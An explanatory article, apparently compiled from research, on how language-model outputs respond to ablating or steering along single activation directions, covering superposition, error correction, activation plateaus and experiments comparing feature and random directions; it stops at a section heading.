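# How well language-model reasoning withstands changes along a single activation direction

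## What it means to change one direction in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which represent each piece as a long vector of numbers and revise that vector layer by layer to produce a prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what such networks compute internally, often change these vectors while a model runs to see how the output is affected. The narrowest change of this kind alters a vector along one direction and leaves it the same in the thousands of others. This sometimes changes the model's answer, but often it does not, and an unchanged answer can have several causes that are easy to confuse.

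### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). The full computation from input to prediction is called a forward pass. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head takes information from the vectors of earlier tokens and adds a result to the current token's vector. The MLP processes each token's vector separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the vector.

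Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the embedding plus everything that earlier parts have written:

x = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here x is a list of d real numbers (a point in R^d), e is the embedding, and each c is the output of one component, such as a head or an MLP. The dimension d may be a few hundred in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A component's output stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 3 can directly affect an MLP in layer 30.

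After the last layer, the model rescales x (normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For a given input, a logit is therefore close to a weighted sum of the entries of x. Since x is itself a sum, each component contributes a share of the logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this share the component's direct effect, which excludes any effect the component has through later layers.

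### Directions and features

A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the same space as x. The component of x along v is the number v·x, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The coordinate axes are arbitrary. As Elhage and colleagues point out, if you rotated the whole residual stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. An interesting direction will usually mix many coordinates.

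Directions matter because models may use them to represent features, which are properties of the input or of the computation, such as the language of a text or the truth of a statement. A good deal of evidence supports this hypothesis for many features. The residual stream has limited room for these directions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and *Weight Patching* (2026) shows in its formulas that each neuron writes along one fixed vector, scaled by its activation. Models seem to represent more features than the stream has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, a change along one feature's direction slightly alters the readings along many others.

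### Three interventions, worked in three dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has only three dimensions. The embedding contributes (1, 1, 0), a head writes (3, 0, 0) and an MLP writes (0, 1, 1), so x = (4, 2, 1). Take the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The component of x along v is 4. The model must choose between the names Mary and John, and Mary's logit exceeds John's by the sum of the second and third entries of x, which is 3. Assume that later layers do not respond to changes in x and that normalisation has no effect.

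Ablation replaces a component's contribution c to the sum x with another value a, giving x' = x − c + a. Zero ablation sets a to zero. Mean ablation sets a to the component's average output over many inputs, say (1, 0, 0). Resample ablation sets a to the component's output on some other input, say (−1, 2, 0).

Directional ablation ignores who wrote what and subtracts everything that lies along v:

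x' = x − v(v·x)

Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction:

x' = x + αv

| Change | Resulting vector | Component along v | Mary's logit minus John's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Head, zero ablation | (1, 2, 1) | 2.2 | 3 |
| Head, mean ablation | (2, 2, 1) | 2.8 | 3 |
| Head, resample ablation | (0, 4, 1) | 3.2 | 5 |
| Directional ablation of v | (1.6, −1.2, 1) | 0 | −0.2 |
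| Steering, α = 2 | (5.2, 3.6, 1) | 6 | 4.6 |
| Steering, α = −2 | (2.8, 0.4, 1) | 2 | 1.4 |

Zeroing the head removes less than half of the component along v, because the embedding and the MLP also write along v. Experiments on a head and on a direction therefore test different claims, even when the head is the largest contributor to that direction. Directional ablation is equivalent to steering with α = −(v·x), recomputed for every token, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount to every token.

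In the resample row, replacing the head's output moved the logit difference from 3 to 5, even though the head contributed nothing to the choice of name. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this "spoofing", which happens when the replacement inserts information that is false or that conflicts with the rest. An ablation can also hurt a model by deletion, when it removes information the model needed. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested this on the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So most of the harm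 in a standard ablation came from the replacement. Zero is not a neutral replacement either, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, though *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found it significantly less damaging than the mean in image networks.

The choice of replacement matters more in some experiments than in others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the three replacements give results within seven points of each other when one removes the parts that a prediction depends on. When one keeps only those parts and replaces everything else, the prediction stays the same in 33% of cases with zero replacement and in 3% with resampling.

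Later layers can undo directional ablation by writing the direction back in. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore takes a direction found at layer 40 of an 80-layer model and subtracts it at all 80 layers. A gentler variant, the counterpart of resampling, replaces the component along v with its value on another prompt. If prompts A and B have components p_A and p_B, the activation x_B on prompt B becomes x_B + (p_A − p_B)v.

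### What counts as a changed output

The last column of the table gives the logit difference, the measure Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust most in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. It is nearly linear in the residual stream, so it reflects partial effects, and it is unaffected by changes that raise both names' logits equally. However, it can improve even when a change damages the model indiscriminately. Such damage pushes all the model's predictions towards uniform, so if the model had favoured the wrong name, the difference will shift towards the right one.

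The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens. With P the probabilities of the intact model and Q those of the altered one,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t)/Q(t)]

summed over every token t. It is zero only if nothing has changed, and it counts changes in either direction, including many that have no bearing on the task.

Task accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. It is what most people care about, but it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. In the last row of the table, steering with α = −2 cuts the logit difference from 3 to 1.4. If Mary and John were the only two tokens, Mary's probability would fall from 95% to 80% and the KL divergence would be about 0.10 (in natural-log units), but accuracy would stay the same because Mary would still be the more likely answer. Probabilities also mislead, because adding 2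 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that the last token of a sentence's subject looked considerably more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

For longer outputs, researchers must also decide whether "unchanged" refers to the words or to the behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* includes a random-direction control, which applies the same ablation along a randomly chosen direction. In one run, the control changed the text of 42 of 50 completions but left the behaviour under study in place.

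### Two senses of reasoning

"Reasoning" sometimes means computation inside a single forward pass. The model reads a problem and must produce the answer as the next token, so any intermediate conclusion exists only as activations. *A Implies B* (2024) studies propositional logic this way. It moves the activations of attention heads between an original and an altered problem and scores the result by logit difference.

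The other sense is chain of thought, the multi-step reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Each token takes its own forward pass and then becomes input for all later passes. In a thousand-token solution, a researcher can intervene at every token or at only one. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of the final answer, which comes many computations after any particular activation. Evidence about one sense does not carry over to the other without further argument, because changing a direction might shift the logits at one step without affecting the final answer, or shift them imperceptibly at each step and still make the solution wrong.

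### Why an output may stay the same

The simplest explanation is that the model never used the direction. In the three-dimensional example, x has component 4 along (1, 0, 0). Removing it gives (0, 2, 1), but the logit difference is still 3. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the general condition: if every later part of the model multiplies v by a matrix that sends it to zero, no change along v can reach the output. The activation's component along v may still differ reliably between prompts, so a researcher can find a feature there that plays no part in the computation.

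They also show that a changed output does not prove that the model normally uses the direction. Their example combines a disconnected direction, along which activations differ between two prompts without affecting the output, with a dormant direction, along which activations could affect the output but normally do not vary. Swapping the component along the combined direction changes the answer, because the difference along the disconnected direction also shifts the activation along the dormant one, which affects the output through a route the model was not using.

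The direction may also matter even though the answer stayed the same, because the dose was too small to flip it, as with α = −2 above. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) steered a model from English towards Chinese and still got non-Chinese characters 17% of the time. Tuning the strength reduced this to 11%. Ablations have doses too, although nobody sets them deliberately. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place them on a scale where 1 is the intact signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal, and find that the positions of zero and mean ablation depend on the data. A continuous measure or a larger dose will usually reveal that the dose was too small.

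Redundancy means that another part of the model carries the same information. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as an OR gate, in which a component C is active if either A or B is active. Both are normally active, so corrupting only one of them leaves C active. Their effect on C appears only when both are corrupted.

Under compensation, by contrast, later parts of the model change their output to offset the loss. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, so later parts must have made up the other 0.3. A well-known instance occurs in the indirect-object task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three attention heads that chiefly supply the name changes a logit margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads that can do the same job take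 over. They also prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a part that does nothing in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it. The difference appears only after the primary heads are removed.

In absorption, later layers shrink the displacement, so the model needs no substitute for the lost information. If each layer halved the displacement, about a thousandth of it would remain after ten layers. Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial activations into the middle of several models and found that, over the following layers, the growth in their length came to resemble that of natural activations. They interpret this as a drift back into the regions that natural text occupies. Where layers shrink displacements this way, the output hardly responds to small perturbations, a flat range that researchers call an activation plateau.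 Even the logit difference then barely changes, whereas without absorption, a change that is merely too small still shifts it proportionately.

When a model writes out its reasoning, it can also recover from an intervention by correcting earlier text in later tokens. Suppose an intervention makes a model write that 17 × 6 is 112. Two lines later, the model checks the product, writes 102 and finishes with the right answer. The change reached the output in full, with no other component compensating for it and no layer shrinking it, and the model corrected the error by reading what it had written. Final-answer accuracy would show no effect from the intervention.

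## Theory: what high dimension and distributed processing do and do not protect against

High dimension and distributed processing protect a language model against some kinds of damage, but usually protect it least against the kind an experimenter inflicts after finding a feature's direction. Four arguments suggest that no single direction should matter much, and each is partly right but applies to a different kind of damage. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so one direction is a tiny part of it. The model spreads each piece of information over many units, so it loses little when one of them is removed. The many dimensions also leave room for spare copies, and later layers correct small remaining errors.

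### Random and chosen directions

Suppose a later part of the model depends on the activation x only through v·x, its component along a unit vector v. Pick another unit vector u at random, and choose the axes so that v lies along the first one. Then u·v is the first entry of u. The squares of u's d entries add up to 1, and u is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages 1/d. The overlap u·v therefore has a typical size of 1/√d.

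*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) lists a dimension of 4,096 for OLMo-7B, an open language model. At that dimension, a random direction typically overlaps v by 1/64. Moving an activation by 20% of its length (its norm) in a random direction therefore typically changes the reading along v by 0.2/64, or about 0.3% of that length. Moving it equally far along v changes the reading by the full 20%. Random directions almost never come close to this effect, since fewer than one in a billion overlaps v by even 0.1.

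If an activation points in a random direction, its component along v is about 1/64 of its length, so a push along v of 20% of that length is about 13 times as large as the component it changes. Ablating v in such an activation removes only 1/4,096 of its squared length. But later layers read the activation x through dot products, so the part of the model that reads v loses its entire signal. The share of an activation's length that lies along a direction is therefore a poor guide to how much the direction matters.

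The random push moves thousands of readings slightly instead of moving one a lot, but the squared movements over any 4,096 perpendicular directions add up to the same total. This limits what we can conclude from a random-direction control. If steering along v changes an answer and an equally long random push does not, then v is special. The result doesn't show that the model resists perturbation in general, because the random push moved the relevant reading only a sixty-fourth as far as steering did.

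The same arithmetic lies behind a well-known weakness of image classifiers. If each of the n inputs to a weighted sum changes by ε, with the sign chosen to match its weight, every change increases the sum. If the weights have average magnitude m, the total increase is εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. With random signs, most of the changes would cancel, leaving a shift of about εm√n if the weights are similar in size. For n = 4,096, the shift with matched signs is again 64 times as large as the shift with random signs.

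In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) hypothesised that neural networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", even though they are not linear overall. They changed every pixel of an image by the same amount, using the sign of the loss gradient to decide whether to raise or lower it. One network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. High dimension therefore protects against directions that nobody chose, but it can make a network more vulnerable to a chosen direction, because many changes too small to notice add up.

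### Copies and graceful degradation

The claim that spreading information across many units protects it from damage is older than deep learning. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described networks in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Destroying a few units slightly degrades many patterns but need not erase any. Connectionists, who used such networks as models of the mind, called this graceful degradation.

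How much redundancy helps depends on the model's original margin. Suppose k copies of a feature each add c to the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one, and everything else adds b. The margin is then kc + b, and losing one copy lowers it by c, which is 1/k of the margin if b is zero. The answer flips only if the original margin was smaller than c, that is, if kc + b < c.

With four copies worth 2 each and b = 0, losing one copy lowers the margin from 8 to 6 and the answer stays the same. On a harder question, where the rest of the evidence points the wrong way and b = −7, the margin falls from 1 to −1 and the answer changes. Degradation is therefore graceful only on average, since accuracy over a thousand questions declines gradually while the answer to each question with a thin margin flips outright. Longer reasoning creates more opportunities for a flip. If one step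 in a hundred has a margin that thin, and the steps are independent, a 100-step solution has only a 37% chance of containing no flips, although the model may notice a mistake later.

Extra copies do not protect against directional ablation if they all lie along the same direction. If k heads each write one copy along v, ablating one head deletes only its copy, but ablating v once deletes them all.

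A single ablation can remove every copy of a feature, even when the copies lie along different directions, if they always rise and fall together. Suppose they lie along perpendicular directions v₁ to vₖ. Ablating v₁ removes only one copy. But the copies' joint contribution is always a multiple of v₁ + … + vₖ, so ablating that single direction removes them all, whichever part of the model reads them. Subtracting the average activation without the feature from the average with it gives exactly this direction. For the feature to survive such an ablation, the copies would have to vary separately or sit in the vectors of other tokens, or later layers would have to compute the feature again.

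Small trained networks sometimes distribute their computations across many neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network that used extra width to spread each computation as widely as possible, which reduced its error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews another experiment, in which 50 neurons handled 100 features. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. If a feature's neurons contribute equally, losing one removes about a sixth of its signal. However, the network spread its features this way when the training loss raised errors to the fourth power. Under the usual squared error, it computed half of the features and dropped the rest.

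### Room for features or room for copies

The theory of superposition suggests that a model benefits more from using spare dimensions to store additional features than to store copies of existing ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, and the compressed vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value fᵢ. To recover a value, the network takes the dot product of the compressed vector and that feature's direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When each feature was active only 10% of the time, it stored all five, with directions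 pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Features interfere with each other when their directions overlap. If the directions have length 1, reading along wᵢ gives fᵢ plus a term (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ for every other active feature j. Shi and colleagues work through the case of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU turns them into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If all three features are active with the same value, their vectors cancel, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

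If a model with 4,096 dimensions represents ten features per dimension, it has 40,960 features in all. A classical bound, which Shi and colleagues derive, implies that the squared overlaps between one feature's direction and all the others sum to at least 40,960/4,096 − 1 = 9, on average across features. The typical overlap per pair is then about 1/67, so even the best possible packing is barely better than choosing directions at random. With 100 features active at value 1 and overlaps of random sign, the interference on a reading would be about 0.15. With all 40,960 active, it would be about 3, or three times the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at a time.

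Extra copies of a feature use up this room. Shi and colleagues report a bound on the features' capacities. A feature's capacity is 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all others and falls as it overlaps with them. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so with ten features per dimension they average at most a tenth. If the model gave every feature a second direction as a backup that could work alone, it would have 81,920 directions, with 200 active at a time, and the interference on each reading would rise from about 0.15 to about 0.22. The bound does not rule out spare copies in a real model, but a model with them must represent fewer features or read them less accurately. Training rewards better prediction, so it does little to favor backups that protect against an experimenter's changes.

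Superposition also makes a network easier to attack. Each reading responds slightly to many other features, so small changes to all of them can add up, as they do in the image classifiers. In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reports that superposition and robustness affect each other. Elhage and colleagues are hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition explains.

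### Why computing in superposition needs error correction

A neural network can store more features than it can compute with the same number of neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of logical tasks, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, whereas the number they can store may grow exponentially with n. The limit applies to a network design that must handle any task in the class, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, one specialised task may need fewer neurons. Still, a model that had to compute everything twice as a safeguard would use up its capacity to compute features, which is much more limited than its capacity to store them.

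Such computation needs error correction because features share neurons and can interfere with each other. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes how one layer can compute the logical AND of every pair of features, where each feature is 0 or 1 and only a few are 1 at a time. A separate neuron could handle each pair, since ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) is 1 only when both features are 1, but the number of neurons would then grow with the square of the number of features. In the paper's construction, each neuron instead receives a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are active. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a pair approximates the AND of that pair. Other active features sometimes make these neurons fire when they should not, but this is rare because few features are active, and averaging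 keeps the resulting error small.

However, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so small errors can grow exponentially with depth. If each layer tripled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would reach 0.81 after four layers, and a 0 could be read as a 1. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with a correction layer, which moves readings near 0 closer to 0 and readings near 1 closer to 1. If the correction layer divided the error by five, an error of 0.01 would grow to 0.03 in the computing layer and then shrink to 0.006 in the correction layer, so errors would not build up.

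Adler and Shavit's network removes the error completely. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) explains that the network applies a threshold after every stage, which gives it a higher capacity than the more approximate scheme of Hänni and colleagues. Adler and Shavit's main construction assumes that at most a small, fixed number of features are active at once, and the resources it needs rise steeply with that number.

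A correction layer removes a small push from an experimenter just as it removes interference, which is one way absorption could work. If a reading has moved from 0 to 0.1, or from 1 to 0.8, the layer restores the original value. But if directional ablation has taken an active feature from 1 to 0, the layer cannot restore it, because 0 is also a valid value. The layer leaves the reading at 0 and removes any interference that has been added to it. Recovering the feature takes either redundancy or compensation, and superposition leaves little room for spare copies.

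It is unclear how well these results describe language models. The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, which is much weaker than showing that training finds them. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real features may take more than two values and may not all be sparse, and Shi and colleagues note that their argument for deep networks is only a proof sketch. The results also hold only for very large networks. The stated bounds usually omit some factors, including the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features.

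The evidence on whether training produces computation in superposition is mixed. In an earlier version of the experiment with 50 neurons and 100 features, the network did better than 50 separate computations could, which looked like computation in superposition. But Shi and colleagues report that later researchers traced this advantage to a linear term mixed into the target, and that it disappeared when they removed the term. Adler and Shavit, however, cite follow-up work in which small networks learned one of their mechanisms through ordinary training. This mechanism routes inputs into overlapping channels for particular outputs.

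Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable along some direction. A successful probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) is therefore weak evidence that any later layer uses the direction it finds.

### Predictions for random directions, features and mixtures

The example with 40,960 features gives rough predictions. If 100 of them are active at value 1, with nearly perpendicular directions, the activation has a length of about 10, and a push of 20% has a length of 2. Suppose that later layers round each reading to 0 or 1, with the threshold at 0.5, and ignore the interference that was already there. For features that are inactive before the push:

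| Direction of the push | Change in the most affected reading after a 20% push | Push needed to move a reading by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 2 | 5% of the activation's length |
| Equal mixture of two features | 1.4 | 7% |
| Random | about 0.13 | about 75% |

A random push of 20% should therefore do almost nothing, because it typically changes a reading by only 0.03, well below the interference that the model already has to tolerate. A push along a feature's direction should hardly change the output until the reading crosses the threshold, and then change it abruptly. A weak steering vector and a strong one could therefore give opposite impressions of the same feature. Subtracting a little of an active feature should likewise have no effect, while removing all of it should have the full effect unless the model has another source for the information.

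The mixture is the most informative case. A push along an equal mixture of two perpendicular feature directions moves each reading by only 1/√2 of its length, so it must be about 1.4 times as long to bring either reading to the threshold. A model that responded only to the total length of a push would show no such difference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turn this into a formula. For a push q and feature directions fᵢ, they model the response as an increasing function of

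Σ wᵢ |fᵢ·q|ᵖ

where wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to feature i. With p = 2, a push shared equally between two equally sensitive features has the same effect as a push of the same length along one of them. The sum is then a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent axes as there are dimensions, so it cannot favour 40,960 directions over their mixtures in a space of 4,096. With p above 2 it can. At p = 4 the mixture must be 1.19 times as long as the single-feature push for the same effect, and as p grows without limit the ratio approaches the 1.41 of a sharp threshold.

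If error correction works feature by feature, the exponent should therefore be above 2 for true feature directions and about 2 for random ones. The exponents that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured in language models fit this pattern. They caution that a flat response to small pushes could also come from a general pull back towards natural activations, like the one Finlayson and colleagues proposed, which would not require features to be fixed directions. They consider this explanation broadly consistent with their results too.

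## Measuring the output as a perturbation grows

A single ablation or steering run measures the effect of a change of only one size. To test whether small changes affect the output, researchers push an activation progressively further in one direction and record the output at each step. In trained models, small pushes have little effect, especially in early layers. The experiments also suggest that a push along a likely feature starts to change the output noticeably at a slightly shorter length than a push split between two features.

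### Rotating an activation step by step

The usual starting point is the activation of a short prompt's last token in an early layer. Call it a. Adding a multiple of a direction d would change both the length of a and where it points, so many researchers rotate a towards d instead. They subtract from d its component along a and scale the remainder to length 1. With u for the result and ‖a‖ for the length of a, the activation at angle α is

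a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ u

Rotating an activation changes its direction but not its length. At 90°, the rotated activation has no component along the original direction. A rotation by α moves the activation by 2 sin(α/2) times its length, so a 10° rotation moves it by 17% of its length and a 40° rotation by 68%.

The researcher replaces the activation a with a(α), runs the remaining layers and compares the result with the unperturbed run. The comparison may use the KL divergence between the two next-token predictions, or the distance between the two activations at a late layer. If later layers simply passed the displacement on, this distance would grow almost linearly. If they absorb small displacements, the curve stays low at first and then rises sharply.

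Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found such curves in GPT-2 small. They rotated activations from ten-token snippets of web text near the start of the model, and the KL divergence barely changed until about 40°. When they started from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change at once. So the plateau surrounds the activations that text produces, but not other points in the same part of the space.

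Part of this flatness could come from the measure, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. In the earlier case, where Mary's logit exceeds John's by 3, cutting the difference by 0.4 gives a KL divergence of 0.004. Cutting it by 1.6, four times as much, gives 0.096, which is over twenty times as large. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports a step-shaped curve even when the model is perturbed just before the unembedding, where no layers remain to absorb the change.

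They therefore measured the distance between activations after the last layer. Those curves also rise sharply at some point, but before that they slope gently rather than staying flat. A small perturbation on the plateau does reach the output, though weakened.

### Choosing a fair random direction

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that rotating one real activation towards another raised the KL divergence sooner than rotating it towards an artificial vector. They reasoned that two real activations differ in a few hundred features, so a perturbation from one towards the other is concentrated in those, whereas a random perturbation is spread thinly over all the model's features.

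The result depends heavily on how the random directions are drawn. Directions drawn uniformly had much less effect than directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a uniformly drawn direction mostly points where they vary little. Almost any meaningful direction will therefore seem to have an unusually large effect when compared with uniformly drawn ones.

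This problem affected an early result about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. As Giglemiani and colleagues recount, Gurnee (2024) replaced early activations with their SAE reconstructions and found that this raised the KL divergence more than substituting random vectors equally far from the originals. The SAE errors seemed to fall in unusually harmful directions. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that the errors no longer stood out against a better baseline. Heimersheim then added a note to the report on plateaus that the baseline might also largely explain the difference between real and random directions.

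Giglemiani and colleagues measured the same difference as a distance at the last layer. On average, the output changed fastest after moving 20.6 towards a real activation and 26.2 towards a random one (a typical activation has a length of about 56). However, they drew their random targets from the same kind of distribution, so Heimersheim's doubt applies here too.

Their main experiment built artificial activations from SAE latents. The plateaus around these activations were weaker than those around real ones, even when the artificial activations matched real ones in how often the latents are active and how much their directions overlap. An intervention that first moves an activation to an unnatural place may therefore make the model look more fragile than it normally is.

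### Stable regions and where they come from

Janiak and colleagues moved an activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another, rather than rotating it towards a chosen direction. They did this after the first layer and recorded how much of the total change in the output had occurred at each point. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, and then hardly changed again. They call the stretches where the output hardly changed "stable regions".

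They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. The jump was steeper in larger models, over a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and grew steeper as training went on. Models with random initial weights gave nearly straight lines, so stable regions develop during training rather than from high dimension alone. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

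It is less clear what the regions represent. They may separate tokens rather than meanings, since after a single layer an activation probably still reflects its own token more than the passage around it. In Janiak and colleagues' large sample, the pairs with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token, and some had nothing else in common (one pair shares only a final comma). The pairs with the steepest curves ended in different tokens. Janiak and colleagues suggest instead that the regions follow differences in meaning, because the curve was nearly straight between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust".

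Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced how the plateaus form in GPT-2 Large. They used prompts that differ only in the last token and measured the perturbation's effect at every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little and steepened the boundary between them. The number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement mattered most, though early layers contributed more than late ones.

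To see which part of a layer causes the plateaus, they froze the attention outputs at their average over all steps, so that these could not respond to the perturbation. The plateaus remained. When they froze the MLP outputs in the same way, the plateaus vanished. A version of the model without its usual normalisation gave almost identical curves, but it was fine-tuned from the ordinary model, so it may have inherited the behaviour.

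In these prompts, then, MLPs across many layers absorb the perturbation. This makes experiments at different depths hard to compare, because a perturbation in layer 2 passes through many more MLPs than the same perturbation in layer 30. Some pairs of prompts gave fairly straight curves in the trained model too, so the results don't apply to every pair.

### One direction against a mixture of two

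A plateau alone doesn't show that a model corrects errors feature by feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore tested the prediction that a perturbation along an even mixture of two feature directions must be larger to leave the plateau than one along either direction alone.

The experiments mainly used Gemma-2-9B. They rotated last-token activations at layer 2 for 30 five-token snippets and took the median distance at the second-to-last layer. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the smaller of the two directions' separate peak distances. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the distance exceeds this threshold.

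Their best candidates for features were contrastive directions, each the average difference between activations on matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, covering concepts such as gender, wealth and tense as well as natural and programming languages, and kept the 318 pairs of directions that overlap by less than 0.1.

They made the two directions perpendicular to each other and to the activation, then rotated the activation towards mixtures of the form cos(φ) d₁ + sin(φ) d₂. The mixture is pure d₁ at φ = 0°, an equal mix at 45° and pure d₂ at 90°. Rotating by α moves the activation by ‖a‖ sin(α) cos(φ) along d₁ and ‖a‖ sin(α) sin(φ) along d₂.

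In their response model, the plateau breaks when the weighted sum of these two displacements, each raised to the power p, reaches a fixed level. The breaking angles α₁ and α₂ of the pure directions determine the weights. Substituting them gives

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

Here α is the breaking angle of the mixture, so p is the only unknown. If the two bracketed terms are plotted as axes, the breaking points form a quarter circle when p = 2 and bulge towards a square as p grows. Because each axis has its own scale, p doesn't depend on how sensitive the model is to either direction by itself. For wealth and gender, the best fit was p = 2.40.

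The size of this effect is easy to work out for two equally sensitive directions. An even mixture of length L has a component of L/√2 along each, so the sum is 2(L/√2)ᵖ. A pure push of length K gives Kᵖ. The two are equal when

L/K = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

This ratio is 1 at p = 2 and 1.046 at p = 2.3, so at p = 2.3 the mixture needs about 5% more displacement. If a pure direction left the plateau at 30°, the mixture would leave it at about 31.5°.

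| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra displacement for an even mixture, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random difference | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
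| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

MELBO searches for directions with the largest effect on later activations, without using labelled examples. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. The random-difference directions are the strictest control because they average the differences between randomly paired activations, and so share the covariance that made earlier comparisons misleading. The contrastive directions are clearly separated from this control, the SAE latents are barely separated from it, and the interval for MELBO overlaps with it.

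The contrastive result held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It also held when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the text or the measure of the output, with mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63. As they turned contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from 2.4 to 2.

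The effect is consistent but small. At some angles, the wealth or gender direction changed the output more than even a purely random direction did in only 63% of the snippets.

### Why the exponent has to exceed 2

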